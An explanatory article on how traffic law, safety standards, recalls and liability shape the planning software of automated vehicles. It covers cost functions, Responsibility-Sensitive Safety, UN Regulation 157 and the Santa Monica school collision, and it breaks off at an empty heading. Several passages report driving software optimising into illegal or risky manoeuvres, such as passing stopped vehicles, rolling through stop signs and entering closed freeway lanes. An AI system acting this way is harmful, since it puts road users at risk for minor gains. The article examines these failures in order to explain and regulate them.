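# How regulation and corporate liability constrain autonomous vehicle decision-making

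## How an automated vehicle chooses its route and manoeuvres

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. These vehicles range from cars that hold their lane while a human watches to robotaxis that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. On every trip, the software makes decisions that human drivers make without much thought, such as which road to take, how long to wait behind a delivery van, and whether a gap in traffic is big enough. Each decision involves trade-offs between time, comfort, legality and risk, and developers determine how the software weighs them. Governments, courts and insurers put pressure on developers through traffic rules, approvals, permits, recalls, lawsuits and premiums. How the software makes decisions determines where that pressure can affect its choices.

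### Who is driving

Engineers and regulators take most of their vocabulary from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard that defines six levels of automation. At Level 0, a human does all the driving. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. Level 1 software either steers or controls the speed, and Level 2 software does both while a human supervises throughout. From Level 3 upward, the software does all the driving within stated conditions, and the hardware and software together are called an automated driving system, or ADS. A Level 3 system still needs a person who can take over on request but need not watch the road. A Level 4 system doesn't need this person because it can bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself if something fails. A Level 5 system has the same capabilities, with no limits on where and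 when it can drive.

The levels describe how driving tasks are divided between the person and the system, not how well either performs them. A driver who stops paying attention while cruise control is on is still the driver. A person in the driver's seat of a Level 4 vehicle is a passenger while the system is on and becomes the driver again after switching it off. SAE International uses "driver" only for humans, so by its definition a robotaxi that is driving itself has no driver. Courts and legislatures need not adopt this definition, and the standard includes a warning that "driver" and "operator" may have other meanings in law. A level applies to the feature in use rather than permanently to the car, and one company can offer features at different levels. Tesla sells its customers driver assistance under the name Full Self-Driving and also runs robotaxis with an ADS.

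An ADS below Level 5 works only within its operating scope (the industry term is "operational design domain"), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which its developer designed it. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Commercial scopes are much wider and change over time. By November 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had opened freeways to its cars in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

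### From destination to steering

To plan a trip, routing software typically treats the map as a network of road segments, gives each segment a weight based mostly on expected travel time, and searches for the path with the lowest total. SAE excludes route selection from the driving task itself and lists it among the fleet operator's jobs. So a dangerous route and a dangerous lane change may come from different software and different teams.

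The route then reaches the driving software as short instructions. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a set of Waymo slides from 2025, shows a router passing commands such as "turn left" to a learned model, which returns the points the car should drive through next. The software's reading of the scene can also change the route. In an example from Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a vehicle is on fire ahead, and the model's reading of the scene can send the car another way even though the lanes may be physically clear.

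Waymo's cars next perceive their surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. One network quickly combines these signals to detect objects and their positions, because the car may have to react at once, for example when a child steps out from behind a parked car. A second network, trained with Google's Gemini model, handles scenes that need interpretation, such as a police officer waving traffic around a wreck.

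The system must also predict what other road users will do, since a gap is safe only if the car behind keeps its speed. Prediction errors are easy to confuse with perception errors, but the software may locate a bus to the centimetre and still wrongly predict whether it will pull out. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) describes Waymo's current design, in which a single network produces both the predictions about other road users and the car's own driving actions.

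The planner chooses the vehicle's next route or movement. A classic planner generates candidate manoeuvres (stay, creep forward, change lane), scores each one and picks the best. Waymo adds a separate onboard validation layer that verifies the paths its learned model proposes, although the company's account lists no specific traffic rules that the layer enforces.

When the automated driving system (ADS) cannot decide what to do, it can request information or advice from a remote assistant. The assistant might draw a new path around unannounced roadworks, or look through the cameras and confirm that a large object in the lane is an empty bag. Remote assistants do not steer or brake. Someone who does so from a distance is a remote driver, a separate role that is treated differently in law. The ADS keeps driving throughout, but it relies on the assistant's answer, and a wrong answer can lead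 it to drive badly. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a case in Austin in January 2026 in which a remote agent mistakenly answered "No" before the vehicle illegally passed the bus.

### Costs, weights and a worked example

The classic planner scores manoeuvres with a cost function. This is a sum of everything the planner should avoid, each item multiplied by a weight that expresses how much it matters. If $c_i(m)$ is the amount of the $i$-th undesirable thing in manoeuvre $m$, and $w_i$ is its weight, the planner picks the manoeuvre with the lowest

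$$C(m)=\sum_i w_i\,c_i(m).$$

A hard constraint, by contrast, excludes a manoeuvre before any scoring takes place, so the manoeuvre cannot be chosen however well it would score on other criteria.

In an illustrative case with invented numbers, a car comes up behind a stopped vehicle that it may not legally pass. Waiting carries a penalty of 30 points for delay. Passing carries 50 points for the violation and 1 for the risk of a collision, so the car waits. Then the developer installs a new prediction model. Under its forecasts, the waiting car counts as "impeding" the other vehicle, which raises the penalty for waiting from 30 points to 70.

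| | Wait | Pass illegally |
|---|---|---|
| Old prediction model | 30 (delay) = 30 | 50 (violation) + 1 (risk) = 51 |
| New prediction model | 30 (delay) + 40 (impeding) = 70 | 50 (violation) + 1 (risk) = 51 |

The car passes, as it would have with any new penalty above 21 points. Nobody lowered the weight on breaking the law, and passing did not become safer. The change came from a part of the system whose engineers may have been testing something else, such as how accurately it forecasts the movements of other vehicles, which the new model could well do better.

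Raising the violation to 100 points would fix this case, but only until another penalty or a long enough delay pushed the total for waiting above 101. A hard constraint against passing would have kept the car in place whether waiting scored 70 points or 7,000. But a car that may never pass will sit behind a broken-down lorry until someone intervenes, and writing traffic law as constraints with the right exceptions is a large subject of its own. Waymo described similar behaviour in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator. Its cars stopped for school buses and then moved off so as not to impede them.

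### What learning has replaced

Leading developers no longer rely on a hand-written table of this sort. *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, a December 2025 article in Understanding AI, describes the change at three companies. Wayve, a start-up, trained one network to handle the whole task. Tesla dropped its older modular code a couple of years before the article appeared. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, explained that the old code had been easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". Waymo kept separate components but trains them together, or "end to end", using errors in the final driving decision also to correct the networks that feed into it.

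Some research planners are only partly open to inspection. In *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026) trained a network to score each path that the vehicle could physically follow. Their planner had fewer collisions than most planners that output a path directly. An engineer can inspect each score, but it is harder to explain why the network produced it.

The benefit of learning costs rather than writing them by hand is less clear than the industry's enthusiasm might suggest. *PLAN-S* (2026) tested a planner on NAVSIM, a public driving benchmark. The planner scored 88.29 without a cost map, 88.88 with hand-written costs plus a learned correction, and 89.07 with fully learned costs, a further gain of about a fifth of a point. On a sub-score for keeping a safe time margin before a collision, the mixed and fully learned versions tied at 97.5, against 94.9 without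 a map. Further tests in the paper found that written and learned costs were useful in different kinds of scene.

Developers of a learned driving model still have to weigh legality against delay, but they do so in training. Waymo trains its driving model partly by reinforcement learning, in which the software practises in simulation and receives rewards or penalties for what it does. Somebody has to decide how large the penalty for an illegal pass should be relative to the penalty for a delay. After training, no line of code contains that relative weight. A regulator or a plaintiff's expert who asked to see it would find the training penalties, if the company had kept them, and millions of network parameters that nobody can read as a ranking. They would have to watch how the car behaves instead.

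A company must be able to prove that its automated driving system is safe, which is hard when engineers can't see how the system reaches its decisions. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, called a single network "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale, and Understanding AI gives this difficulty as one reason. With separate components, Waymo's engineers can at least check whether the perception network found every object in a scene before they ask whether the car responded to them correctly.

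### Dangerous optimisation

The car that passes at 51 points has done what its cost function required. This is a small case of dangerous optimisation, in which a system serves one of its goals by choosing a route or manoeuvre with a risk that a careful driver would refuse. *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an introduction by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives an extreme hypothetical example. A passenger asks an obedient car to get to the airport as fast as possible. The car does "not what you wanted but literally what you asked for", and the passenger arrives chased by helicopters and covered in vomit.

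Unlike the car in the story, which has a single goal, real planners have many. A robotaxi passenger enters only a destination, so the developer has to specify the right objectives. Failures also look milder than in the story. Typically, the car is careful in most respects but compromises on one. This can happen in three ways, which require different fixes.

An automated vehicle can detect an object but give it the wrong weight when choosing a manoeuvre. In May 2024, a Waymo car without passengers hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could happen when the perception system had assigned the pole "a low damage score", the pole stood in the car's intended path, the map showed no hard road edge around it, and nothing else nearby gave the car a reason to steer clear. Waymo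 changed how the software responds to poles and added the missing edges to the map. The map change is close to adding a constraint as a backup for the weight.

A planner can have a sound way of ranking manoeuvres and still choose badly if the car fails to recognise its situation. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that in April 2026 it recorded six events in Phoenix in which its cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway construction zones. Neither a heavy weight on avoiding construction zones nor a hard constraint against entering them helps a car that has not recognised that it is in one.

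In October 2020 Tesla gave some users of its driver assistance software a "rolling stop" function, which let the car go through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without halting. Engineers had deliberately specified when breaking the rule seemed safe. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions, including that the user had enabled the function, no relevant cars, pedestrians or cyclists were near the junction, visibility was good enough, and no road into the junction had a limit above 30 mph. Tesla knew of no crashes from the function, but decided to disable it in January 2022 after two meetings with the regulator. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles.

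Waymo told The Wall Street Journal that it had been trying to make its cars more "confidently assertive" (*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, 2025). The presenter of WUKY's interview *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) connected that change with abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns. Waymo intended the assertiveness but not necessarily the U-turns, which could be a side effect of shifting the general balance between progress and caution. The public also has mixed views about how cautious the cars should be. One San Francisco resident felt torn after hearing that a Waymo had rolled through a stop, because she did not want to be stuck behind a car that stops fully on a quiet street with nobody around.

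The categories also overlap, sometimes in the developer's own diagnosis. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo attributed this to "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone, so the cause could be wrong weights, failed recognition or both. Outsiders have less information than the developer. A petition received in September 2026 alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, citing three links to video footage. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records that the agency opened a review on 9 October. Video of a speeding car does not show whether it missed the signs, gave the limit too little weight, or was designed to keep pace with traffic.

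### Where law can act

Law can reach this process at four points: the constraints, the weights, the operating scope and the decision to release software.

Constraints are the most direct way for regulation to shape a vehicle's decisions. A legislature or regulator can forbid a manoeuvre, whatever its benefits, and the developer can remove it from the options the planner considers. Tesla did roughly this when it disabled the rolling stop. This method requires a rule precise enough to program and a car that can detect when the rule applies.

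Regulation and liability mostly influence the weights indirectly. No US regulator sets them, but fines, damages and recalls cost the company money, which gives it a reason to make the software penalise the outcomes that lead to them. A recall can come close to dictating an order of priority. The remedy Waymo filed in July 2026 was to "more appropriately prioritize construction zones over other freeway hazards", along with better recognition and lower speeds.

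Restricting the operating scope is cruder because it also stops safe trips, but it can be done before anyone knows whether a weight, a sensor or a design choice was at fault. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported that California regulators took Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways in November 2026 after repeated construction-zone incidents, and that the company paused freeway rides across the country.

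The remaining step is the release of new software, which is where the invented car above went wrong. Waymo says it releases an improved version only once its safety framework "confirms the absence of unreasonable risk". *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes an earlier form of that review, followed by monitoring of whether the cars perform as the approval assumed. The law can require evidence before a release or hold the company to account afterwards, but in the United States the developer largely decides whether the software is safe enough. Under Waymo's own rule, the construction-zone update of June 2026 must have passed this review. On 30 November, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the company had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes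 and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

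## Turning traffic law into rules a planner can follow

Some traffic rules are almost ready to become hard constraints in a planner. A speed limit, for example, is a number that the planner can compare with the car's measured speed. Many of the most important rules are vaguer. Drivers must keep a safe distance, take reasonable care or slow down when conditions require it, and each driver works out what that means on a particular street. Courts settle disputed cases after a collision, but a developer has to turn these rules into numbers beforehand for every car in the fleet.

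### From legal text to formula

The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes two ways to translate traffic law into formal rules. Some researchers write the rules by hand in a formal logic, and others extract them from the legal text, often with large language models. Much of the handwritten work uses temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must be true always, eventually or until something else happens. Several groups have used it to encode parts of the German traffic code, including following distances and limits on overtaking. A program can then check a planned path against every encoded rule before the car follows it.

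German law says that the distance to the vehicle ahead must generally be large enough to stop safely even if that vehicle brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), a system in which a language model proposes manoeuvres and a separate program verifies them, writes this as

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{precedes}\rightarrow\text{keeps\_safe\_distance}),$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at all times". In words, whenever another vehicle is ahead, the car keeps a safe distance from it. That is hardly more precise than the statute. The real content is in the definition of a safe distance, which *SanDRA* takes from earlier work on German motorway rules:

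$$d_{\text{safe}} = v\,t_d+\frac{v^2}{2|a_{\min}|}-\frac{v_{\text{obs}}^2}{2|a_{\text{obs,min}}|}.$$

The car travels at speed $v$ and covers $v\,t_d$ metres during its reaction time $t_d$. The middle term is the distance it then needs to stop. The last term is the distance that the vehicle ahead, travelling at $v_{\text{obs}}$, covers while it brakes. The car can subtract this distance because it adds to the room in front. The two values of $a$ are the vehicles' maximum decelerations.

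The formula omits the word "generally", so, taken literally, it is violated as soon as another driver cuts in and shortens the gap, although few people would blame the car behind. UN Regulation 157, an international rule for automated lane keeping, requires the car in this case to restore its following distance at the next available opportunity, without harsh braking unless there is an emergency. A formula needs many such exceptions before it matches what drivers understand the law to mean.

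Some temporal logics also measure the margin by which a car keeps or breaks a rule. Being five metres too close then counts as worse than being half a metre too close, so a planner that cannot comply fully can minimise the violation. *SanDRA* keeps the traffic rules out of the language model's prompt, because the model might interpret them ambiguously, and applies them in the verification step instead. The same arrangement would suit learned planners, because an engineer can test each proposed path without knowing how the planner weighs the law.

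Researchers have recently tried to automate more of the translation. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) turns ordinary-language traffic rules into Prolog, a programming language for logical inference, and *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives driving requirements for particular scenarios from traffic laws. If a statute gives no numerical value, neither approach can extract one from it.

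"Reasonable" is hard to turn into a rule, as delegates negotiating a new UN regulation on automated driving found in spring 2026. Their draft would require an automated driving system (ADS) not to disrupt traffic unreasonably. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rule-making, summarises a British proposal to reword the guidance on this requirement. Under the proposed wording, a car may join from a slip road, slow for traffic lights and wait at an unprotected turn, even though other drivers have to adjust their speed. Human drivers understand this without being told, but a programmer who took "disruption" to mean making anyone else slow down would build a car that could not merge into heavy traffic.

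### A following distance with numbers in it

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known attempt to define careful driving mathematically. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving technology company Mobileye, set it out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They began with the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A driver who planned for the worst everyone else might do could not drive at all, so careful drivers make reasonable assumptions about other people. RSS requires the developer to write these assumptions down.

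The model formalises five common-sense rules. A car must not hit the car in front or cut in recklessly. It must give way to someone already in its path even when it has priority, take care where it can't see, and avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted rules whose safety they could prove, because they thought test mileage would never be enough. By their estimate, showing statistically that a car causes one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the count would start again whenever someone changed the planning software.

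For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right\}.$$

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time.
- $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ is the most that the rear car might accelerate before it responds.
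- $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ is the least braking that the rear car will then apply.
- $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car.

Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s (about 45 mph). The response time is 0.5 s, the rear car might accelerate at 3 m/s² during it, and the front car might brake at up to 8 m/s². If the rear car will brake at 4 m/s² or more, the formula gives

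$$10+0.4+57.8-25\approx 43\text{ m}.$$

Raising the rear car's guaranteed braking to 6 m/s² reduces the third term to 38.5 m and the gap to about 24 m. With the same speeds and formula, the following time falls from 2.2 seconds to 1.2 seconds. Other assumptions also change the gap. The *SanDRA* formula, which leaves out acceleration during the response time, gives 35 m where RSS gives 43 m.

| Assumption | Safe gap at 20 m/s |
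|---|---|
| Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more | 43 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 24 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² or more | 14 m |
| Rear car brakes at 4 m/s², front car could stop instantly | 68 m |

When the distance falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear car may carry on for the response time but must then brake at least as hard as the formula assumed until the distance is safe again. A developer who chooses 6 m/s² gets a car that can keep shorter gaps and fit into traffic more easily, but it brakes more sharply when something goes wrong, which its passengers and the driver behind may not welcome. On a wet road, the car may not be able to brake that hard.

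Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always responds this way never hits the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. A collision can't happen while the distance is safe, and once the distance becomes unsafe, the required braking stops the car in time. In traffic, the planner calculates a separate limit on acceleration for each nearby vehicle and obeys the strictest, so RSS works as a hard constraint.

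Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that regulators should set these values, since they determine what every driver may expect of the others. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, similarly argues that where RSS draws the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. An engineer can calculate the gap that follows from a value of 6 m/s², but can't show by calculation that the value is right.

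IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, lists the kinds of behaviour by other road users that a safety model should make assumptions about, such as how hard the vehicle ahead may brake. The standard is voluntary and does not set values for these assumptions, so as of late 2026 a company can follow it with either cautious or optimistic numbers, unless a regulator or a contract requires more.

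### The competent driver as a yardstick

UN Regulation 157 gives numerical limits for automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for motorway-type roads. It entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations (2020) treaty record. The regulation's text, from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets a minimum time gap for each speed up to 60 km/h. At 60 km/h, a car must stay 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 m, behind the vehicle ahead. Under the assumptions in the example above, RSS would require about 33 m at that speed if the car brakes at 4 m/s² and 19 m if it brakes at 6 m/s². Above 60 km/h, the regulation refers back to the following distances in national law.

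It also defines when a car must avoid a vehicle that cuts in front of it. The test uses the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the difference in speed, $v_{\text{rel}}$. The car must avoid the crash if

$$\text{TTC}>\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\times 6\text{ m/s}^2}+0.35\text{ s}.$$

The fraction is the time to collision at which braking at 6 m/s² would be just enough to prevent a crash, and the extra 0.35 s in effect allows for the delay before the brakes work. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) when a van pulls in ahead at 15 m/s. The difference is 10 m/s, so the threshold is 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 s, which is a gap of 11.8 m. If the van is 15 m ahead, the time to collision is 1.5 s and the car must avoid a collision. If the van is 10 m ahead, the time is 1.0 s and the car is not required to avoid one.

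The measurement starts when the van's front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking. The test applies only if the van holds its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s before that point. Even when these conditions are not met, the system may not switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy. Fault is irrelevant to the test, so the automated car must avoid any crash that the test defines as avoidable, even if the van driver cut in recklessly.

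An annex to the regulation describes two computer models of a "competent and careful" driver. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a publication from the European Commission's research centre, explains that the models separate crashes an ADS should prevent from those it could not. In principle, an assessor replays a dangerous event with the model driver in place of the ADS. If the model driver avoids the crash, the ADS should have avoided it too.

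It therefore matters a great deal whether the model resembles a careful person, and the evidence that it does is weak. In simulations of 38 near-crashes recorded on real roads, both models behaved rather differently from the human drivers, and one generally braked later than they did. Researchers have begun to check their results against more than one model. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) generates traffic conflicts and substitutes a reference driver for the car under test to decide who was responsible. It uses one of the two UN models as its main reference, partly because that model brakes gradually as danger increases, as people tend to. It then repeats the check with the other UN model and with RSS to see whether the result depends on the choice of model.

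Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles for self-driving vehicles. The principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than average human driving, which includes driving while tired, drunk or distracted by a phone. British law already defines careless and dangerous driving by comparison with a competent and careful driver, and courts use a similar standard, the reasonable driver, in negligence claims.

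The Act became law in May 2024, but it cannot govern approvals until the safety principles and further regulations are in place. The government's timetable put full implementation in the second half of 2027, so in late 2026 the standard is law but not yet the test a British robotaxi service must meet. The standard also describes how safe the driving should be but gives little guidance on which manoeuvre to choose. If it is applied as an average over all driving, a fleet could meet it by keeping excellent following distances, even if it behaved around school buses in a way no careful driver would. Whether such a fleet would pass depends largely on whether the safety principles assess particular kinds of behaviour or only totals.

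### When two rules conflict

A car sometimes can't obey every traffic rule at once. In 2019, engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving company, proposed handling this with "rulebooks", which are lists of rules in order of priority. Each manoeuvre gets a score for how badly it violates each rule. When comparing two manoeuvres, the planner prefers the one with the smaller violation of the highest-ranked rule on which they differ. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies this kind of ordering, called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way.

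Suppose a rulebook gives top priority to avoiding collisions, then to avoiding illegal passing, then to avoiding delay. A car stuck behind a vehicle it may not legally pass will wait, however long the delay, because waiting violates only the lowest-priority rule. The developer would have to reorder the rules to change that result, and a regulator could ask for the list and read it.

Ranking rules, unlike weighting them, can keep the car from ever moving. Passing anything carries a small risk of collision, and if the top rule counts every such risk, the planner will always choose to stay still. The rule needs a threshold below which two manoeuvres count as equally safe, so that the next rule can decide between them. RSS can supply one because it classifies each distance as either safe or unsafe, but any threshold again raises the question of who chooses the numbers.

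When a delivery van blocks a lane beside a solid line, a human driver looks ahead, crosses the line and returns. A planner that ranks obeying the line above making progress stays behind the van until it moves. If the ranking is reversed, the planner may also cross the line to get around a queue at a traffic light. The exceptions to the two rules matter more than their order. Britain's Highway Code, for example, lets a driver cross a solid white line that otherwise forbids crossing if this is necessary to pass a stationary vehicle and the road is clear. A programmer can encode that exception, but the car has to distinguish a parked van from one waiting for a green light, and somebody has to define "necessary" and "clear".

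The UNECE regulation is more mechanical. It allows a lane-keeping car to move partly into the next lane to get around an obstacle only if a normal lane change is impossible and the manoeuvre does not increase the risk to anyone. The car should aim to keep the extra sideways acceleration within 1 m/s², must assess the other lane if it goes more than a metre over the marking, and should return fully to its lane afterwards. It must also comply with national traffic rules, so this permission does not settle whether it may cross a solid line. In an emergency, Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* says that a car should swerve over a lane line to avoid a sudden obstacle if it can do so without causing another collision.

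Since July 2021, section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act has required a driverless vehicle that could continue only by breaking traffic law to put itself in a minimal-risk condition, which usually means stopping somewhere safe. The vehicle then proposes manoeuvres to a human technical supervisor, who decides whether to allow one. This avoids programming vehicles to break the law on their own, but it causes a delay and takes up a supervisor's time whenever a van blocks the road. The rule is also far stricter than Tesla's approach to rolling stops.

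The same section sets priorities for crashes that the car cannot avoid. The accident-avoidance system must aim to prevent and reduce harm. If it cannot avoid harming one thing or another, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If it must endanger one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. A developer may therefore program the car to hit a fence to spare a cyclist, but may not program it to give a child more weight than a pensioner.

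These rules are in force in late 2026 for vehicles under Germany's driverless regime, and a planner could implement them as the highest-priority rules in a rulebook. They give little guidance on everyday driving, in which a planner changes the odds of a crash long before one becomes unavoidable. The ban on weighing personal characteristics allows a car to slow down near children, because the car is responding to how unpredictably they move, well before it has to choose between people.

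### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reconstructs the collision using footage from a school surveillance camera and the car's cameras. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went around its front and crossed quickly behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

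Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) presents the braking as a success. The car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company's peer-reviewed model indicates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the car hit her with less than a fifth of the energy it would have had with a human driving. That is a large benefit, and a slower reaction could easily have caused a serious injury.

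Some facts reported at the time also favour the car. The police told Axios that, according to preliminary information, the girl had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard (*Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*, 2026). The speed limit there was 25 mph, so the Waymo was 8 mph below it.

On 28 January, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE26001, into whether the Waymo car had exercised "appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the young pedestrians nearby. A crossing guard, other children and several double-parked vehicles were in the area. The agency said it would examine how the system is intended to behave around schools at drop-off time, including whether it keeps to posted speed limits, and what the car did after the impact. According to Axios's summary, Waymo's position was that the vehicle had performed exactly as planned,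 in which case the planned behaviour itself needs examining.

Waymo's comparison with a human assumes a driver already in the same situation and estimates how quickly that driver would brake. It does not address whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph past a queue of cars from which parents were dropping off children. This hazard occurs at schools every weekday morning, and the Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school.

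The collision happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph school zone. Braking at a given rate over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, a reduction of about 17² − 6² = 253, while a car starting at 15 mph needs a reduction of only 15² = 225 to stop. By this rough estimate, a car that had stayed at 15 mph for another 40 feet and braked just as hard from the same point would have stopped before reaching her. The speeds are rounded and the margin is small, but driving 2 mph slower might have prevented the collision.

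A car that treats the posted limit as its only speed rule may accelerate as soon as it passes the sign, even though children beyond the sign are no safer. California's basic speed law also forbids driving faster than is reasonable or prudent for the conditions, so Waymo's car could have been driving too fast at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. This rule fits the case best, but it is also the hardest to program. The evidence supports Waymo on how its car reacted but leaves real doubt about how it approached. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary account in March 2026.

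### Fault and risk

Under RSS, the car would probably not be at fault. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss a child hidden behind a parked car and conclude that a vehicle may assume a hidden pedestrian will not jump out into its path. Once the child is visible, the vehicle must respond properly, and if it does, it is not responsible for what follows. On this basis, Mobileye promises in *Implementing the RSS Model* that a car using RSS "will never cause an accident".

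Critics can object that such a car avoids fault and leaves the risk with other people. If RSS is the planner's only safety rule, nothing makes the car slow down beside a row of parked cars. It saves a few seconds, and a child hidden behind a parked car bears the risk. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if all road users follow the rules, but that guarantee doesn't protect a child who breaks them. They also acknowledge that when something blocks the view, a crash can happen for which nobody is clearly responsible.

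Defenders of the model reply that no car can guarantee its own safety in traffic. A car surrounded by others in the middle lane of a motorway cannot protect itself from all of them. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) also calls avoiding every situation in which others could cause a collision "neither meaningful nor possible". RSS also requires more than avoiding blame. A car with a green light must brake for someone stuck in the junction, and a car must take evasive action, if it safely can, when a neighbouring car drifts towards it.

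This answers only part of the objection, because the duty to evade begins when the car can see the danger, and by then its approach speed has already determined much of the outcome. The 2018 paper describes the guarantee as covering the next one or two seconds, but a careful driver starts being careful a street before reaching a school.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) lets the assumed speed of hidden road users vary with the place, the priority rules and other conditions. A regulator could require cars near a school at drop-off time to assume that a running child is behind every stopped vehicle. With a response time of 0.5 s and braking at 8 m/s², a car at 17 mph needs about 7.4 m to stop. If a child might appear 5 m ahead, the car can go no faster than about 13 mph to stop in time, and if 3 m ahead, about 9 mph. Applying that assumption to every row of parked cars would slow much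 of a city's traffic to the pace of a bicycle. Someone therefore has to decide on which streets, and at which hours, the child counts as foreseeable.

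## Approval before a vehicle goes on the road

Before a driverless car carries passengers, someone must decide that it drives well enough. In the United States, the manufacturer decides and declares that the vehicle meets federal standards, a system called self-certification. European countries and Japan use type approval, in which a public authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Both systems developed around equipment tests, such as measurements of braking distance and headlamp brightness, which should give the same result whether the manufacturer or the government does them. Neither system tested driving decisions, such as how fast to pass a school, because a licensed human made them.

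### What American makers certify

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards cover brakes, mirrors, lamps, crash protection and similar features. The manufacturer itself certifies that a new model meets them, then starts selling it. NHTSA does not approve the model beforehand, but can test it later and require a recall if it fails. The standards do not explicitly address fully driverless systems (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026, *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification*), and NHTSA's guidance on automated driving is not binding. A robotaxi built from an ordinary production car can therefore meet every federal standard, even though none of them covers when it overtakes, how long it waits or what it does at a police cordon.

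This gap is awkward to fill because federal law requires each standard to be specific and objective. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Sidley, contrasts this requirement with the looser international approach. A US standard can easily limit stopping distance, but a duty to drive carefully near children would be too subjective, and a manufacturer that had to certify compliance with it could not be sure the certification was true. Some states also require their own permits, which can regulate more of how a vehicle operates.

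### Vehicles without pedals

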